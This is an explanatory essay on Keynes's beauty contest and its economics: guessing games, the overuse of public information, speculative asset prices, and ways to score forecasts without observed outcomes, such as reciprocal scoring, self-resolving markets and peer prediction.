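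Anyone who took the 76% as a measure of the kitten's popularity would overstate it by half. Yet the forecasters made no mistake. Each could name only one animal, so those who expected the kitten to win narrowly gave the same answer as those who expected a landslide. If they had all known the first group's votes, 100% would have picked the kitten.

The better forecasters know public opinion, the more their picks exaggerate the majority. As a simpler case, suppose 60% of people prefer kittens to lorises, and each forecaster asks five randomly chosen people and names the majority's favorite. About 68% of the forecasters will name the kitten. If they each ask twenty-five people, about 85% will. An organizer who wants to know the size of the majority should ask forecasters for that percentage and score their answers.

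In Twenty Cent Paradigms' *Kittens are Cute* (2011), an economics blogger objected that the result does not reflect badly on markets, because the "speculators" in the second group chose the right animal more decisively than the first group. The objection is correct about the ranking. Both groups put the three animals in the same order, so there was no approval gap between them. The blogger also thought the test was too easy, because nobody doubts that kittens are cute, whereas Keynes was writing about investments whose returns ten years ahead are very hard to estimate.

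The test was also easy in another way. If the second group thought the question was about people voting for their real favorites, they had to reason only to Keynes's second degree, without guessing what other guessers would do.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

Economists use a number game to study the higher degrees of guessing what others will guess. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize.

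The average can't be more than 100, so the target, two thirds of the average, can't be more than 66.7, and no player has a reason to choose anything higher. If everyone sees this, nobody chooses more than 66.7, so the target can't be more than 44.4. If everyone sees that too, the limit drops to 29.6, then to 19.8, and so on toward zero. The game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own, is for everyone to choose 0.

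*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports four sessions of the game with 67 people in total. Each group played four rounds, with a prize of 20 German marks per round (about $13 at the time), and saw everyone's numbers after each round. The average in the first round was 36.7, which put the target at about 24.5. Nobody chose 0, which would have lost.

The choices fit a simple account that economists now call *level-k* reasoning. A level-0 player picks at random or settles on an obvious number, so the average level-0 choice is about 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and chooses 22.2, and a level-3 player chooses 14.8. Almost half of the first-round choices were close to 33 or 22, and no more than a tenth were at level 3 or higher.

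Nagel also ran sessions with a target of half the average, where the account predicts clusters around 25 and 12.5. The average choice fell to 27, and again almost half the choices were near one of the two predicted numbers. People choosing at random would not have lowered their choices when the target changed. Most players also didn't seem to be starting at 100 and ruling out impossible numbers, since their choices fit steps down from 50 better than steps down from 100.

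The most successful players were therefore about one step ahead of the typical player. Someone who understood the game completely and assumed everyone else did too would have done worse than someone who stopped at the second step. To do well, a player has to know how far the others will reason, which can't be worked out from the rules alone.

The players chose lower numbers in later rounds, and by the fourth the averages in the four sessions were between 3 and 17. Nagel found little sign that the players had learned to reason more deeply. They kept reasoning in much the same way from a lower starting point. She measured each choice as a number of steps down from the previous round's average. Two steps remained the most common choice, at 31% in the second round and 48% in the fourth, although the share taking three steps also rose, from 12% to 25%.

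Her explanation is that players correct their last mistake. Someone who cut too little from the previous average cuts more the next time, and someone who cut too much cuts less. On average, 73% of the changes in a session went in the direction this rule predicts.

Keynes's contest differs from the guessing game only in that players try to match the average itself, not two thirds of it. Nagel avoided that version because the levels would be impossible to tell apart. A player who started from 50 would choose 50 at any level. The contest also has no unique solution, since any number is an equilibrium if everyone expects it. Repeated reasoning leaves players wherever they started, instead of pulling them toward 0 as it does in the guessing game. They are likely to start from something that everyone can see.

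### Why players overuse what everyone knows

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out how strongly shared information influences players who want to match each other as well as be accurate. Suppose a large group of forecasters is estimating how many days a bridge repair will take. A published report gives an estimate of 40 days. Each forecaster has also made private inquiries, and one of them has been told 80. The report and the inquiries are equally reliable, and their errors are independent.

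If the organizer pays only for accuracy, this forecaster should answer 60, halfway between the two. If the organizer also pays for matching the other forecasters, she has to estimate their average answer. She doesn't know the results of their inquiries, but she expects them to average 60, her best guess of the truth. The others have all read the same report, so she expects their average estimate to be 50, halfway between 60 and the report's 40. By the same reasoning, she expects the average forecaster to think that the others' average estimate is 45. The next step gives 42.5, and further steps approach 40, so her own inquiries matter less with each step.

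In the model, r is the weight that a player puts on matching the others, and 1 − r is the weight on being right. It runs from 0 up to, but not including, 1. A player's best answer is

(1 − r) × (their estimate of the truth) + r × (their estimate of the average answer).

A signal's *precision* is one divided by the variance of its error, so a more reliable signal has higher precision. Let α be the precision of the public signal y (the report) and β the precision of each private signal x (the inquiries). The best estimate of the truth is m = (αy + βx)/(α + β).

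Suppose the other players all give their private signals a weight of k and the public signal a weight of 1 − k. A player then expects the average answer to be km + (1 − k)y, and their own best answer is

(1 − r)m + r[km + (1 − k)y].

The private signal enters this expression only through m, so its total weight is (1 − r + rk)·β/(α + β). All the players are in the same position, so this weight must itself equal k. Solving for k gives

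k = β(1 − r) / [α + β(1 − r)].

Each player weights their private signal as if its precision were 1 − r times its true value. When r is 0.8, the forecaster with the bridge gives her inquiries a weight of one sixth and answers about 47, although she still believes 60 is the best estimate.

The formula also shows how much accuracy is lost. The table gives the expected squared error of one forecaster's answer and of the whole group's average answer when the two signals are equally precise. Errors are scaled so that the report alone has an error of 1.

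| Weight on matching (r) | Weight on private signal | Error of one forecaster | Error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 1/6 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The group's average loses the most accuracy. In a large group, the errors in the private inquiries cancel out, but the error in the report does not, because everyone has used the same report. An organizer who could see the results of the inquiries could average them and learn almost exactly how long the repair will take. Even honest estimates, with r at zero, lose some of this information, because each person sensibly relies partly on the report. Paying people to match each other makes them rely on it much more, and at r = 0.8 the group's average is hardly more accurate than the report alone.

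Nobody in the model is irrational or trying to mislead. The players resemble Prendergast's worker, who shaded his findings toward a rumor about what his manager believed. A public report works like a rumor about what everyone believes. Players give it more weight than its information about the bridge alone would warrant, because it also helps them predict each other's answers.

A weak report can therefore make forecasts less accurate. Suppose that r is 0.8 and the report is 12% as precise as a forecaster's private inquiries. She would minimize her expected squared error by giving the report about 11% of the weight. In equilibrium she gives it 37.5%, and her expected squared error is 56% larger than if nobody had published it. By the same formula, publishing a report reduces accuracy whenever its precision is less than (2r − 1) times that of the private inquiries, which is 60% when r is 0.8.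 When r is below one half, publishing a report always improves accuracy.

Morris and Shin were thinking of central banks and statistical offices, which have to decide whether to release early figures that contain errors. They mention that Australia moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because of concern that noise in the monthly ones was making markets too volatile. They add that if private information has little effect on people's answers, they have less reason to gather it. In the bridge example, some forecasters might stop making inquiries.

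The harm depends on the model's assumption that the group as a whole gains nothing from agreement, because rewards for matching are transferred from players who match badly to players who match well. A forecasting organizer who wants to know the truth also gains nothing from agreement itself. If agreement were useful in itself, as it is when drivers choose a side of the road, a public signal would deserve some of its extra weight. Reciprocal scoring deliberately uses the incentive to match by scoring forecasters on how close they come to the forecasts of another skilled group.

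### Prices as opinions about later prices

Keynes argued that anyone who plans to sell an investment soon is in the same position as the contest's entrants, even though no newspaper rewards investors for agreeing with each other. It makes no sense, he wrote, to pay 25 for an investment that you think is worth 30 if you also think the market will value it at 20 in three months. He called forecasting the psychology of the market *speculation*, and forecasting what an asset will yield over its whole life *enterprise*.

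Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, turned this into a model of prices. An asset pays a fixed amount at the end to those who buy it in the last trading period, while anyone who buys earlier has to sell in the next period. Earlier buyers therefore care about the next period's price, which depends on what the next traders will expect of the price after that. Apart from an adjustment for risk, today's price is the average expectation of tomorrow's average expectation, and so on until the payout.

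Suppose that traders don't adjust for risk or learn from past prices. Everyone knows that the asset was expected to pay 40, but it will really pay 80. Each trader also has a private signal as precise as that public expectation, and the private signals average 80. At every date, the average trader's estimate of the payout is 60, which is also the price in the last trading period. One period earlier, traders are estimating that price instead of the payout, and their average estimate is 50. In the period before that, they estimate the next period's price at 45 on average. The price therefore goes from 45 to 50 to 60 over the three periods, and then the asset pays 80.

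The price is therefore further from the truth than traders' average opinion until the last period, when the two are equal. It also rises every period without any new event. The average trader doesn't foresee this chance to profit. At the first date, traders' expectations of the next price average 45, which is what they are paying. Only someone who already knew that the payout was 80 could have predicted the rise.

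In the full model, traders also learn from past prices, which brings prices closer to the payout. Allen and colleagues prove that the main results still hold on average, once random changes in the asset's supply cancel out. Before the last trading period, the price is still further from the payout than traders' average estimate is, and it adjusts slowly. They compare this to real stock markets, where returns over periods of up to a year tend to continue in the same direction. They acknowledge that the model produces nothing like the rapid rise and sudden crash that most people mean by a bubble.

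### Dividends and patience

The obvious reply to Keynes is that shares, unlike photographs, pay their owners. Someone who buys at 25 and holds receives 30, whatever the market price is in three months. If enough people did this, their buying would push the price up toward 30, and predicting what other investors will pay would amount to predicting the dividends.

Keynes saw this objection. He agreed that such serious-minded investors exist and that a market behaves very differently when they, rather than speculators, predominate. But he thought they were at a disadvantage. They need more money to get through bad periods, and they can't safely borrow much. If they manage money for a committee, their choices will look eccentric, and they can expect little mercy when those choices do badly in the short run.

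In this theory, the extra pull of public information depends on traders' patience. It disappears in a two-period version of the model where the same traders stay until the payout and random supply is so noisy that prices reveal almost nothing. With the numbers above, the price would average 60 in both periods instead of starting at 50. Allen and colleagues add that real markets lie somewhere between the two cases, because some people always have to sell before an asset has made all its payouts. They also cite simulations in which the difference between patient and impatient traders was fairly small.

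Patient traders may still choose to speculate. Cespa and Vives (2012), in *Dynamic trading and asset prices*, studied investors who could all hold an asset to the end, and found that its price could be further from its true value than average opinion is, or closer. In VoxEU's *Expectations and asset prices*, they explain that the result depends partly on trades unrelated to information, such as selling to raise cash. In what they call the Keynesian case, those trades soon reverse, so investors profit by taking the other side and waiting, which leaves prices further from the true value.

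If the trades tend to last and some uncertainty about the payout remains even after everyone's information is pooled, investors follow price trends because a rise probably reflects good news that others have. This brings prices closer to the true value than average opinion, which is too cautious. In the example, the average trader estimates 60 when the traders' combined information points to something much closer to 80, so a price above 60 can be more accurate than the average estimate. Cespa and Vives name this case after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that prices gather knowledge scattered among many people.

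Real markets can't easily settle the question, since nobody knows the true value of a share or what each trader privately thinks it is worth. But in a laboratory, the experimenter sets the dividend. *Price Bubbles Sans Dividend Anchors*, an experimental study of traders' horizons, supports the reply to Keynes. Prices converged to the value implied by the dividends when investors held the stock to maturity and collected them. When investors left the market early and received the going price, prices lost their connection to the dividends and could end up at many different levels. These investors tended to form expectations by projecting prices forward rather than reasoning backward from the final payout.

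In an experiment published in 2022, Evans, Hommes and colleagues varied how far ahead participants had to forecast. When everyone forecast over a short horizon, markets were prone to large and lasting departures from the price that fully rational traders would set. A modest share of long-horizon forecasters was enough for markets to converge to that price.

The strongest laboratory evidence for Keynes comes from Hirota, Kusakawa and colleagues, in *Keynes's Beauty Contest in Stock Markets*. They told five traders in each session that a stock would pay exactly 200 at the end of the third period. These informed traders traded only with each other in the first period. Five newcomers who did not know the dividend joined in the second. The newcomers had seen a board showing three numbers, each equally likely to be the dividend. The numbers averaged 150, 200 or 250, depending on the session. The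 informed traders had seen the same board, so they knew what the newcomers would think the stock was worth.

Across twelve sessions, the newcomers' beliefs significantly affected both the informed traders' offers and the first-period price, even though everyone trading in that period knew that the stock would pay 200. If only the dividend had mattered, the board would have made no difference in that period. The effect appeared both when the informed traders had to leave after the second period and when they could stay and collect the 200.

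Patient traders had good reasons to respond to the board. If buyers who value a stock at 250 are about to arrive, it is worth paying more than 200 now. If sellers will soon accept 150, it is better to save cash, especially since the rules did not allow borrowing. A patient trader could ignore the crowd and collect the guaranteed dividend, but that wasn't necessarily the most profitable choice.

Hirota and colleagues hid the first-period price from the newcomers, who therefore could not use it to correct their beliefs. The aim was to isolate the effect of those beliefs on the informed traders. In an ordinary market, newcomers would see the earlier price and might infer something about the dividend from it. But that price would already reflect the informed traders' guesses about what newcomers believe, so it would be a less reliable guide to the dividend than the informed traders' own knowledge.

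## Scoring forecasts when no outcome will be observed

In the laboratory markets, the experimenter eventually paid a dividend, so patient traders had a fact to rely on. Many important questions have no equivalent. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) gives the example of whether Hillary Clinton would have won the 2016 US presidential election if Russia had not interfered. There may well be a true answer, but nobody can rerun the election to settle a bet on it.

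Other questions resolve too late. In *Mantic Monday 11/1/21* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a tournament on whether nuclear war will destroy civilization by 2100. Few people care how much money they will have in eighty years, and nobody who correctly bets on destruction could collect. Still other questions, such as whether a social media post is misinformation, could be settled in principle, but only at great expense or by a judgment that others would dispute.

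Markets on conditional questions can mislead badly when they are used to get around this problem. Suppose that a severe pandemic wave (300,000 deaths if nothing is done) and a mild one (100,000 deaths) are equally likely, that a mask mandate cuts deaths by 10%, and that governments impose one in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones. Well-informed traders will forecast 234,000 deaths if there is a mandate and 140,000 if there isn't. Both forecasts are correct, yet a politician who compared them would conclude that the mandate would cause 94,000 extra deaths. To judge the policy, the politician needs to know how many people would die with and without a mandate imposed today, with everything else the same, and at most one of those outcomes will ever be observed.

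An organizer who wants forecasts on such questions can pay forecasters a flat fee and hope they try hard, or pay them according to somebody's verdict.

### Paying two teams to predict each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed scoring forecasts against those of other good forecasters, which doesn't require observing the outcome. The organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close they come to the other team's median forecast.

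This is a beauty contest with carefully chosen participants, and as in any beauty contest, they can agree on any answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or do serious modeling and arrive at 500 million. They win a large prize only if all three give the same number, so all answering 0 is an equilibrium, and so is all answering 100 million. But if everyone knows that one of them will do the modeling regardless, and that anyone who does it will get the same result, 500 million is the only answer that can win. Astral Codex Ten similarly suggests including one expert who makes an honest estimate outside the contest, so that the teams don't all settle on a round number like one thousand.

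Karger and colleagues also give a more general argument. In their model, each forecaster gets a private reading of the truth, and working harder makes that reading more precise. Forecasters care somewhat about being right, and the prize makes them care about matching the average forecast. As in Morris and Shin's model, their best report is a weighted average of their estimate of the truth and their estimate of the average forecast.

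In the model, every possible value of the truth is equally likely beforehand, so a forecaster's only information is their own reading, x. That makes x their best estimate of both the truth and everyone else's average, and they report it however much they care about matching others. A larger prize therefore makes people work harder without making them distort their answers.

The proof assumes that forecasters share no information. If they have all read the same report, as in the bridge example, they again have an incentive to overuse it. Real forecasters of pandemic deaths share a lot of information, including published models and the news.

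### Study 1: questions with answers

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, participants recruited online forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, they gave five percentiles, ranging from the 5th (a value they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below) to the 95th. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained.

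The experimenters randomly assigned them to three groups. In the Brier group, the five forecasters closest to the actual outcomes would win $100 prizes. The reciprocal group could win the same prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of *superforecasters*, people who had ranked in the top 2% across several forecasting tournaments. The control group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

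The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations of the control group's errors. Lower values are better, and zero is the control group's mean error. Some very bad forecasts raised that mean, so even the control group's median is negative.

| | Middle estimate | All five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
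| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the middle estimate, the main measure, the two paid groups performed about equally well (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat the control group. The paid groups also worked about equally hard. The median participant spent 44 minutes on the survey under reciprocal scoring, 41 under Brier scoring, and 37 in the control group.

On the full set of percentiles, reciprocal scoring did worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03). By the medians, it produced about two thirds of the improvement over the control group that Brier scoring did. This result is hard to interpret because the measure adds up the squared distance of each percentile from the outcome. Forecasters would do best on it by giving the same number five times, so honestly reporting uncertainty worsens their scores. The reciprocal group's typical range, from lowest percentile to highest, was wider than the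 Brier group's on eight questions and as wide on the other two. Some of the shortfall may therefore reflect wider ranges instead of worse judgment.

A bigger limitation is that the panel and the reciprocal group had different goals. Karger and colleagues had promised the superforecasters on the panel prizes for the best Brier scores, so the panel was trying to predict the facts. The reciprocal group was trying to predict the panel, like the people who forecast the verdicts Elizabeth Van Nostrand reached through her own work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls the setup closer to proxy scoring, where a trusted estimate stands in for the outcome, than to reciprocal scoring.

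On seven of the ten questions, the Brier group's median forecast was closer to the superforecasters' median than the reciprocal group's was, even though the reciprocal group was paid to match it. Most of the differences were small, but they suggest that people told to predict experts mostly tried to answer the question themselves.

### Study 2: thirteen pandemic policies

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues ran a tournament in which each team tried to match the other. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 under current policies, and then under each of eleven new policies and two bundles of policies, assuming immediate adoption. The difference between the two estimates was the policy's estimated effect. The forecasters worked alone for the first four days, then could see their own team's discussion and median.

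The teams largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.83 between their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020. Both expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 that year in the combined forecasts. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to save almost no lives in 2020.

The organizer paid for agreement, so agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* suggests one way the teams' agreement could arise. Alexander looked into the same policies, decided that one published study was clearly the best, and relied on its results. If both teams had done that, they would have agreed closely without knowing anything beyond what the study reported.

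Later research provides a rough check on the forecasts, since the studies and the forecasters defined the policies differently. Karger and colleagues cite a study of 114 European areas that found restrictions on large gatherings among the least effective measures, and their forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second to last. But the forecasters thought a stay-at-home order would be the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

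The baseline questions did resolve. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000 and the 95th percentile was 300,000, but there had already been almost 317,000 deaths by the end of September. Other projections from the time were also too low for 2020, so these misses don't show that reciprocal scoring made the forecasters worse. But two skilled teams can agree and both be wrong, and reciprocal scoring doesn't penalize them for it.

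In an anonymous survey afterward, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. Asked why, seven people said they had treated their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four thought the other team might be biased in a certain direction, and three thought they had information that the other team lacked.

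### The forecaster who knows something the others don't

Those last three forecasters faced the problem that Alexander considers most serious. In Astral Codex Ten, he imagines someone who overhears Vladimir Putin planning to start a nuclear war the next day. She could make a fortune in an ordinary prediction market, and everyone else would learn of the danger from the price. But in a beauty contest she should keep quiet and forecast as if she had heard nothing, because the other teams don't know about the plan. The same goes for someone who has a clever argument that others are unlikely to think of.

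Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. Suppose a forecaster finds an untranslated article and thinks each member of the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it too. If that team has 50 members, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she can safely use the article.

The reply works for information that is merely hard to find. Suppose the article raises her estimate of some risk from 10% to 30%, and the other team would make the same change if one of its members found it. If each member has a 10% chance of finding it, her best report is 29.9%. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the team will miss the article about 95% of the time, and her best report is 11%. Large teams therefore help least with rare insights, which are the ones an organizer most wants to hear about. Even if a forecaster expects someone on the other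 team to have her idea, she has reason to report it only if she also expects that person to persuade a majority of the team.

Alexander was still enthusiastic about the paper, but his remaining doubt in Astral Codex Ten was about trust. A prediction market's record is hard to dismiss as biased, whereas people who distrusted ordinary experts on COVID-19 would have distrusted a panel of forecasters for the same reasons.

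Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued for using the method on threats to human survival, where feedback comes slowly or never. Participants in the later Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made their own forecasts and predicted each other's. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the superforecasters who were best at predicting others put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and those who were worst put it at 7%. Among the subject experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

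*The Returns to Science* suggests that the best predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to favor their lower estimates. But people also tend to assume that others think as they do, so a person with typical opinions will predict others well without understanding them, and a person who thinks the risk is 32% will tend to guess too high. If this explains the scores, they would show only that high estimates were unusual, which was already clear from the estimates themselves.

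### Markets that pay out on their own last forecast

Reciprocal scoring produces two sets of forecasts, each made without the other team's information. In a *self-resolving market*, by contrast, each trader can learn from all the earlier ones. The simplest version is an ordinary market that closes at a time nobody knows in advance and pays traders according to the closing price. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed a version and proved that honesty is an equilibrium in it.

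Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what they know, and reports a probability. After every report, the organizer ends the market with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. The final few forecasters, say k of them, get a flat fee, and everybody else gets paid for improving on the forecast just before theirs. If the previous forecast was p, yours is q and the last one is z, you receive

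z·log(q/p) + (1 − z)·log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

Suppose you move the forecast from 50% to 70%. If the market ends at 80%, you earn 0.17. If it ends at 40%, you lose 0.17. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing. Traders could also hold shares, with a "Yes" share paying 80 cents if the last forecast is 80%.

The payment is linear in z, so your best report is your expected value for the last forecast. If you report honestly and later forecasters believe you, that value is your own probability, because you can't predict which way new information will move them. The same is true of Gooen's judge, who starts from the forecasters' evidence.

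You might still exaggerate your forecast to make the last forecaster more certain. The last forecaster takes your report into account, and the formula gives a higher score for agreeing with a confident forecast than with an uncertain one. Hiding your report from the last forecaster wouldn't solve the problem, because you would then have a reason to move your report toward what you both already knew.

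The flat fees are meant to remove this temptation. Because the final k forecasters get them, the organizer only scores you against someone at least k places after you. By then, so much new information has arrived that yours hardly affects the result. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many places are enough. Suppose each person has one clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. With 45 later forecasters, the last forecast you should expect is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of what you believe, whatever you report. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the number rises to 149.

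Because the market stops at random, forecasters can't know that they are among the last and so can't use that knowledge to stop trying. If k is 45 and the organizer wants about 50 people to be eligible for performance pay, the market should end with probability 1/95 after each report. Every forecaster then has about a 62% chance of being scored and a 38% chance of getting the flat fee.

### What the design assumes and who could manipulate it

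The proof assumes that all forecasters start from the same prior beliefs, update them perfectly, and know that everyone else does too. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that the shared prior is necessary for self-resolving markets to be truthful. The proof also assumes that the forecasters' clues are independent once the true answer is fixed. For example, two forecasters may be misled by different articles, but not by the same one.

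Independent clues also make the last forecast more accurate. With enough of them, the last forecaster almost knows the answer, so paying people to predict that forecast is almost the same as paying them to predict the fact. In the approval identity, t is then close to 1 and f is close to 0. But if every clue comes from the same three newspapers, the later forecasters add very little, and the market may settle on a confident forecast that repeats the newspapers' errors.

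Bayesian Investor's *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024) considers manipulators, who want to move the result for reasons of their own. In an ordinary market, when manipulators push the price away from the truth, others can profit by pushing it back. In a market that pays on its closing price, that profit is unreliable because a manipulator may succeed and set everyone's payout. Srinivasan and colleagues' design resists manipulation better because a manipulator has to make the final report. If 5 out of 100 forecasters are manipulators, the chance that one of them reports last is about 5%.

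This calculation leaves out the other manipulators' effect on later honest forecasters, who will treat their reports as evidence. The damage should be limited, though, because in the model a false report is believable only if some real clue could have produced it. Each manipulator can therefore add about one fake clue to a large number of real ones. Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest averaging several of the last reports, which would reduce the influence of a manipulator who reported last.

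Forecasters could also coordinate on uninformative reports. If they all repeat the same number, nobody improves on anybody else, and all the performance payments are zero. Honest forecasters expect to earn more than that, so this equilibrium is unattractive, unlike the one in which Anna, Bob and Charlie all answer 0. The model also permits an equilibrium in which everybody swaps the meanings of "Yes" and "No." Srinivasan and colleagues left experimental tests of the mechanism to future work.

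### Whether traders take the question at face value

Experiments on the simpler version, which pays on the closing price, have been encouraging. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams note that traders in such a market need something to coordinate on. The question is the one thing they can all see, so the natural convention is to answer it. If everyone expects others to do that, a self-resolving market should behave like an ordinary one. They call this the *face value hypothesis*.

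One study compared markets that were identical except for how they resolved. Trading was very similar, but there were only six participants, and the researchers describe the study as too small for statistical conclusions. Ahlstrom-Vij's later paper, *Self-resolving Information Markets*, found that matched pairs of ordinary and self-resolving markets moved together much more than random pairs did, and that the two types had "practically equivalent" average accuracy.

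Study 1 of reciprocal scoring fits this pattern, since the people paid to match the panel seem to have answered the questions anyway. It is less clear that the convention would hold when a lot of money is at stake. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams point to stock markets, which pay traders according to later prices and still respond to companies' prospects. But stocks also pay dividends, and the laboratory markets became less reliable when traders left before collecting them.

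These tests also have a bias that is hard to avoid. Experimenters can measure accuracy only on questions with known answers, and on those questions traders have the most facts to coordinate on. They have far fewer on a question about deaths from pandemics over the next century.

### Trading evidence along with forecasts

Probabilities alone may not give later forecasters enough information to build on. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) gives an example in which exactly one of three possibilities, H, A and B, is true, and all three seem equally likely at first. One expert has proved that A is false, and another has proved that B is false. Together they know that H is true, but each announces a 50% probability for H. How they should update on each other's announcements depends on how much they think their evidence overlaps. If they think they have the same evidence,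 they will stay at 50%. If they think their evidence is completely different, they will go to 100%. If they consider every degree of overlap equally likely, they will end up at about 69%.

Osipov and Osipov propose combining a self-resolving market with a public chat. Everyone starts with the same amount of play money. The organizer invites them to trade as if the market would resolve according to the truth and to post their evidence in the chat. Trading closes only after a period without trades. The organizer then picks the winning side at random, with the chance of "Yes" equal to the final price, and can convert the winners' play money into real rewards.

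Experts are meant to profit from accepting the invitation. The first expert buys "Yes" shares in H at 33 cents and then posts the proof that A is false. Everybody can check the proof, so the price rises to 50 cents. The second expert buys at 50 cents and posts the proof about B, and the price rises to a dollar. If the first expert had bought shares and said nothing, traders who saw no new evidence would have pushed the price back down to 33 cents. Experts therefore make money only by persuading people, so the organizer gets their reasons as well as a number.

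*From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence* (Osipov and Osipov, 2022) sketched the idea earlier. The idea is still theoretical, and the main argument assumes that traders can verify good evidence, that claims nobody can verify don't move the price, and that there are enough traders without private information to hold the price steady. The 2026 paper cites an experiment that supports the chat. Participants had to work out the order in which three genes activate one another. The market failed to combine the clues in half the cases when each person's clues were private, but the final price matched the correct probability every time when all the clues were public.

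*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling a market on the evidence that traders submit. In its main example, traders bet on which of two AI models is better at some task, and can also submit test questions with answers. After a set number of submissions, the organizer calculates the share of questions each model answers correctly and picks the winner at random, with better odds for the model that scored higher. A model that scores 70% would beat one that scores 60% about 73% of the time at one possible setting, and 99% of the time at a stricter one.

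A trader might try to submit only the questions that favor their side. Hossain and colleagues prove that, under their payment rule, nobody can gain more than a small amount by holding evidence back. The rule doesn't address made-up evidence, so they also propose having an LLM judge check the submissions and letting traders stake money on a challenge. The market then depends on the judge's verdicts about the evidence instead of on what traders think of each other.

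### Rewarding honest answers by comparing them

The third approach, *peer prediction*, is older and can be used on questions of taste or experience as well as fact. It rewards people for honest reports by comparing their reports with other people's. The crude version, *output agreement*, pays two people when they give the same answer. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that this brings out only common knowledge.

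Suppose a restaurant is reputed to please 80% of its diners, but you didn't enjoy your meal. Your experience is some evidence that the restaurant is worse than its reputation, but you still think there is a 70% chance that another diner enjoyed theirs. If the organizer pays you for agreeing with that diner, you can expect to earn more by saying that you enjoyed yours.

The peer prediction method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) scores your report without an observed outcome by treating it as a forecast of what someone else will report. Suppose the organizer knows that someone who disliked a meal should expect the next diner to enjoy it with probability 70%, and that someone who liked it should expect 82.5%. When you report that you disliked it, the organizer scores a forecast of 70% against what the next diner says. If you did dislike it, that forecast matches your belief, so under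 a proper scoring rule reporting honestly gives you the best expected score. With the Brier score, lying would add about 0.016 to your expected penalty.

The organizer has to know the 70% and the 82.5% in advance. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) removes this requirement by asking respondents for their own answer and their prediction of how many others will give each answer. It rewards accurate predictions, and it rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

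Honest answers score well because people reasonably treat their own experience as evidence about others. Suppose you disliked the restaurant and think 30% of diners did too. You know that people who enjoyed it will predict only 17.5%, so you expect the average prediction to be about 21%. You therefore expect "disliked" to be surprisingly common. Someone who enjoyed the meal will expect the same of "enjoyed." Karger and colleagues cite evidence that the method makes people more honest in online surveys. They also describe a variant called choice-matching, which bases a respondent's reward partly on how well the other people who chose the same answer predicted everyone's answers.

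All these methods work poorly when people coordinate. If everybody says "enjoyed" regardless of their meal, the reports agree perfectly and contain no information. When people judge many similar items, an organizer can pay them for agreeing on the same item and charge them for agreeing across different items. Someone who always says "enjoyed" then earns nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on such mechanisms as limited and mixed, with results that depend on whether participants make an effort and whether they can profit from uninformative answers.

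These methods can reward only honesty. If two reviewers both find a polished but incorrect physics answer convincing, peer prediction gives them a reason to say so, but no reason to find the mistake. Whether this limits its use on AI models depends on how the models are trained.

### Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?

People's predictions of each other's answers can sometimes correct an error that most of them share. The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia because Philadelphia is large and famous. A majority vote gives the wrong answer, and weighting votes by confidence may not help, since people who are mistaken can be as sure as people who know.

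Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed choosing the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted. In an example with made-up numbers, 60% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 40% say it is not. Those who say yes expect 78% of people to agree with them. Those who say no know that it is a common mistake, and expect 66% to say yes. The average prediction is therefore that 73% will say yes and 27% will say no. Since 40% actually say no, the method chooses "no", which is correct.

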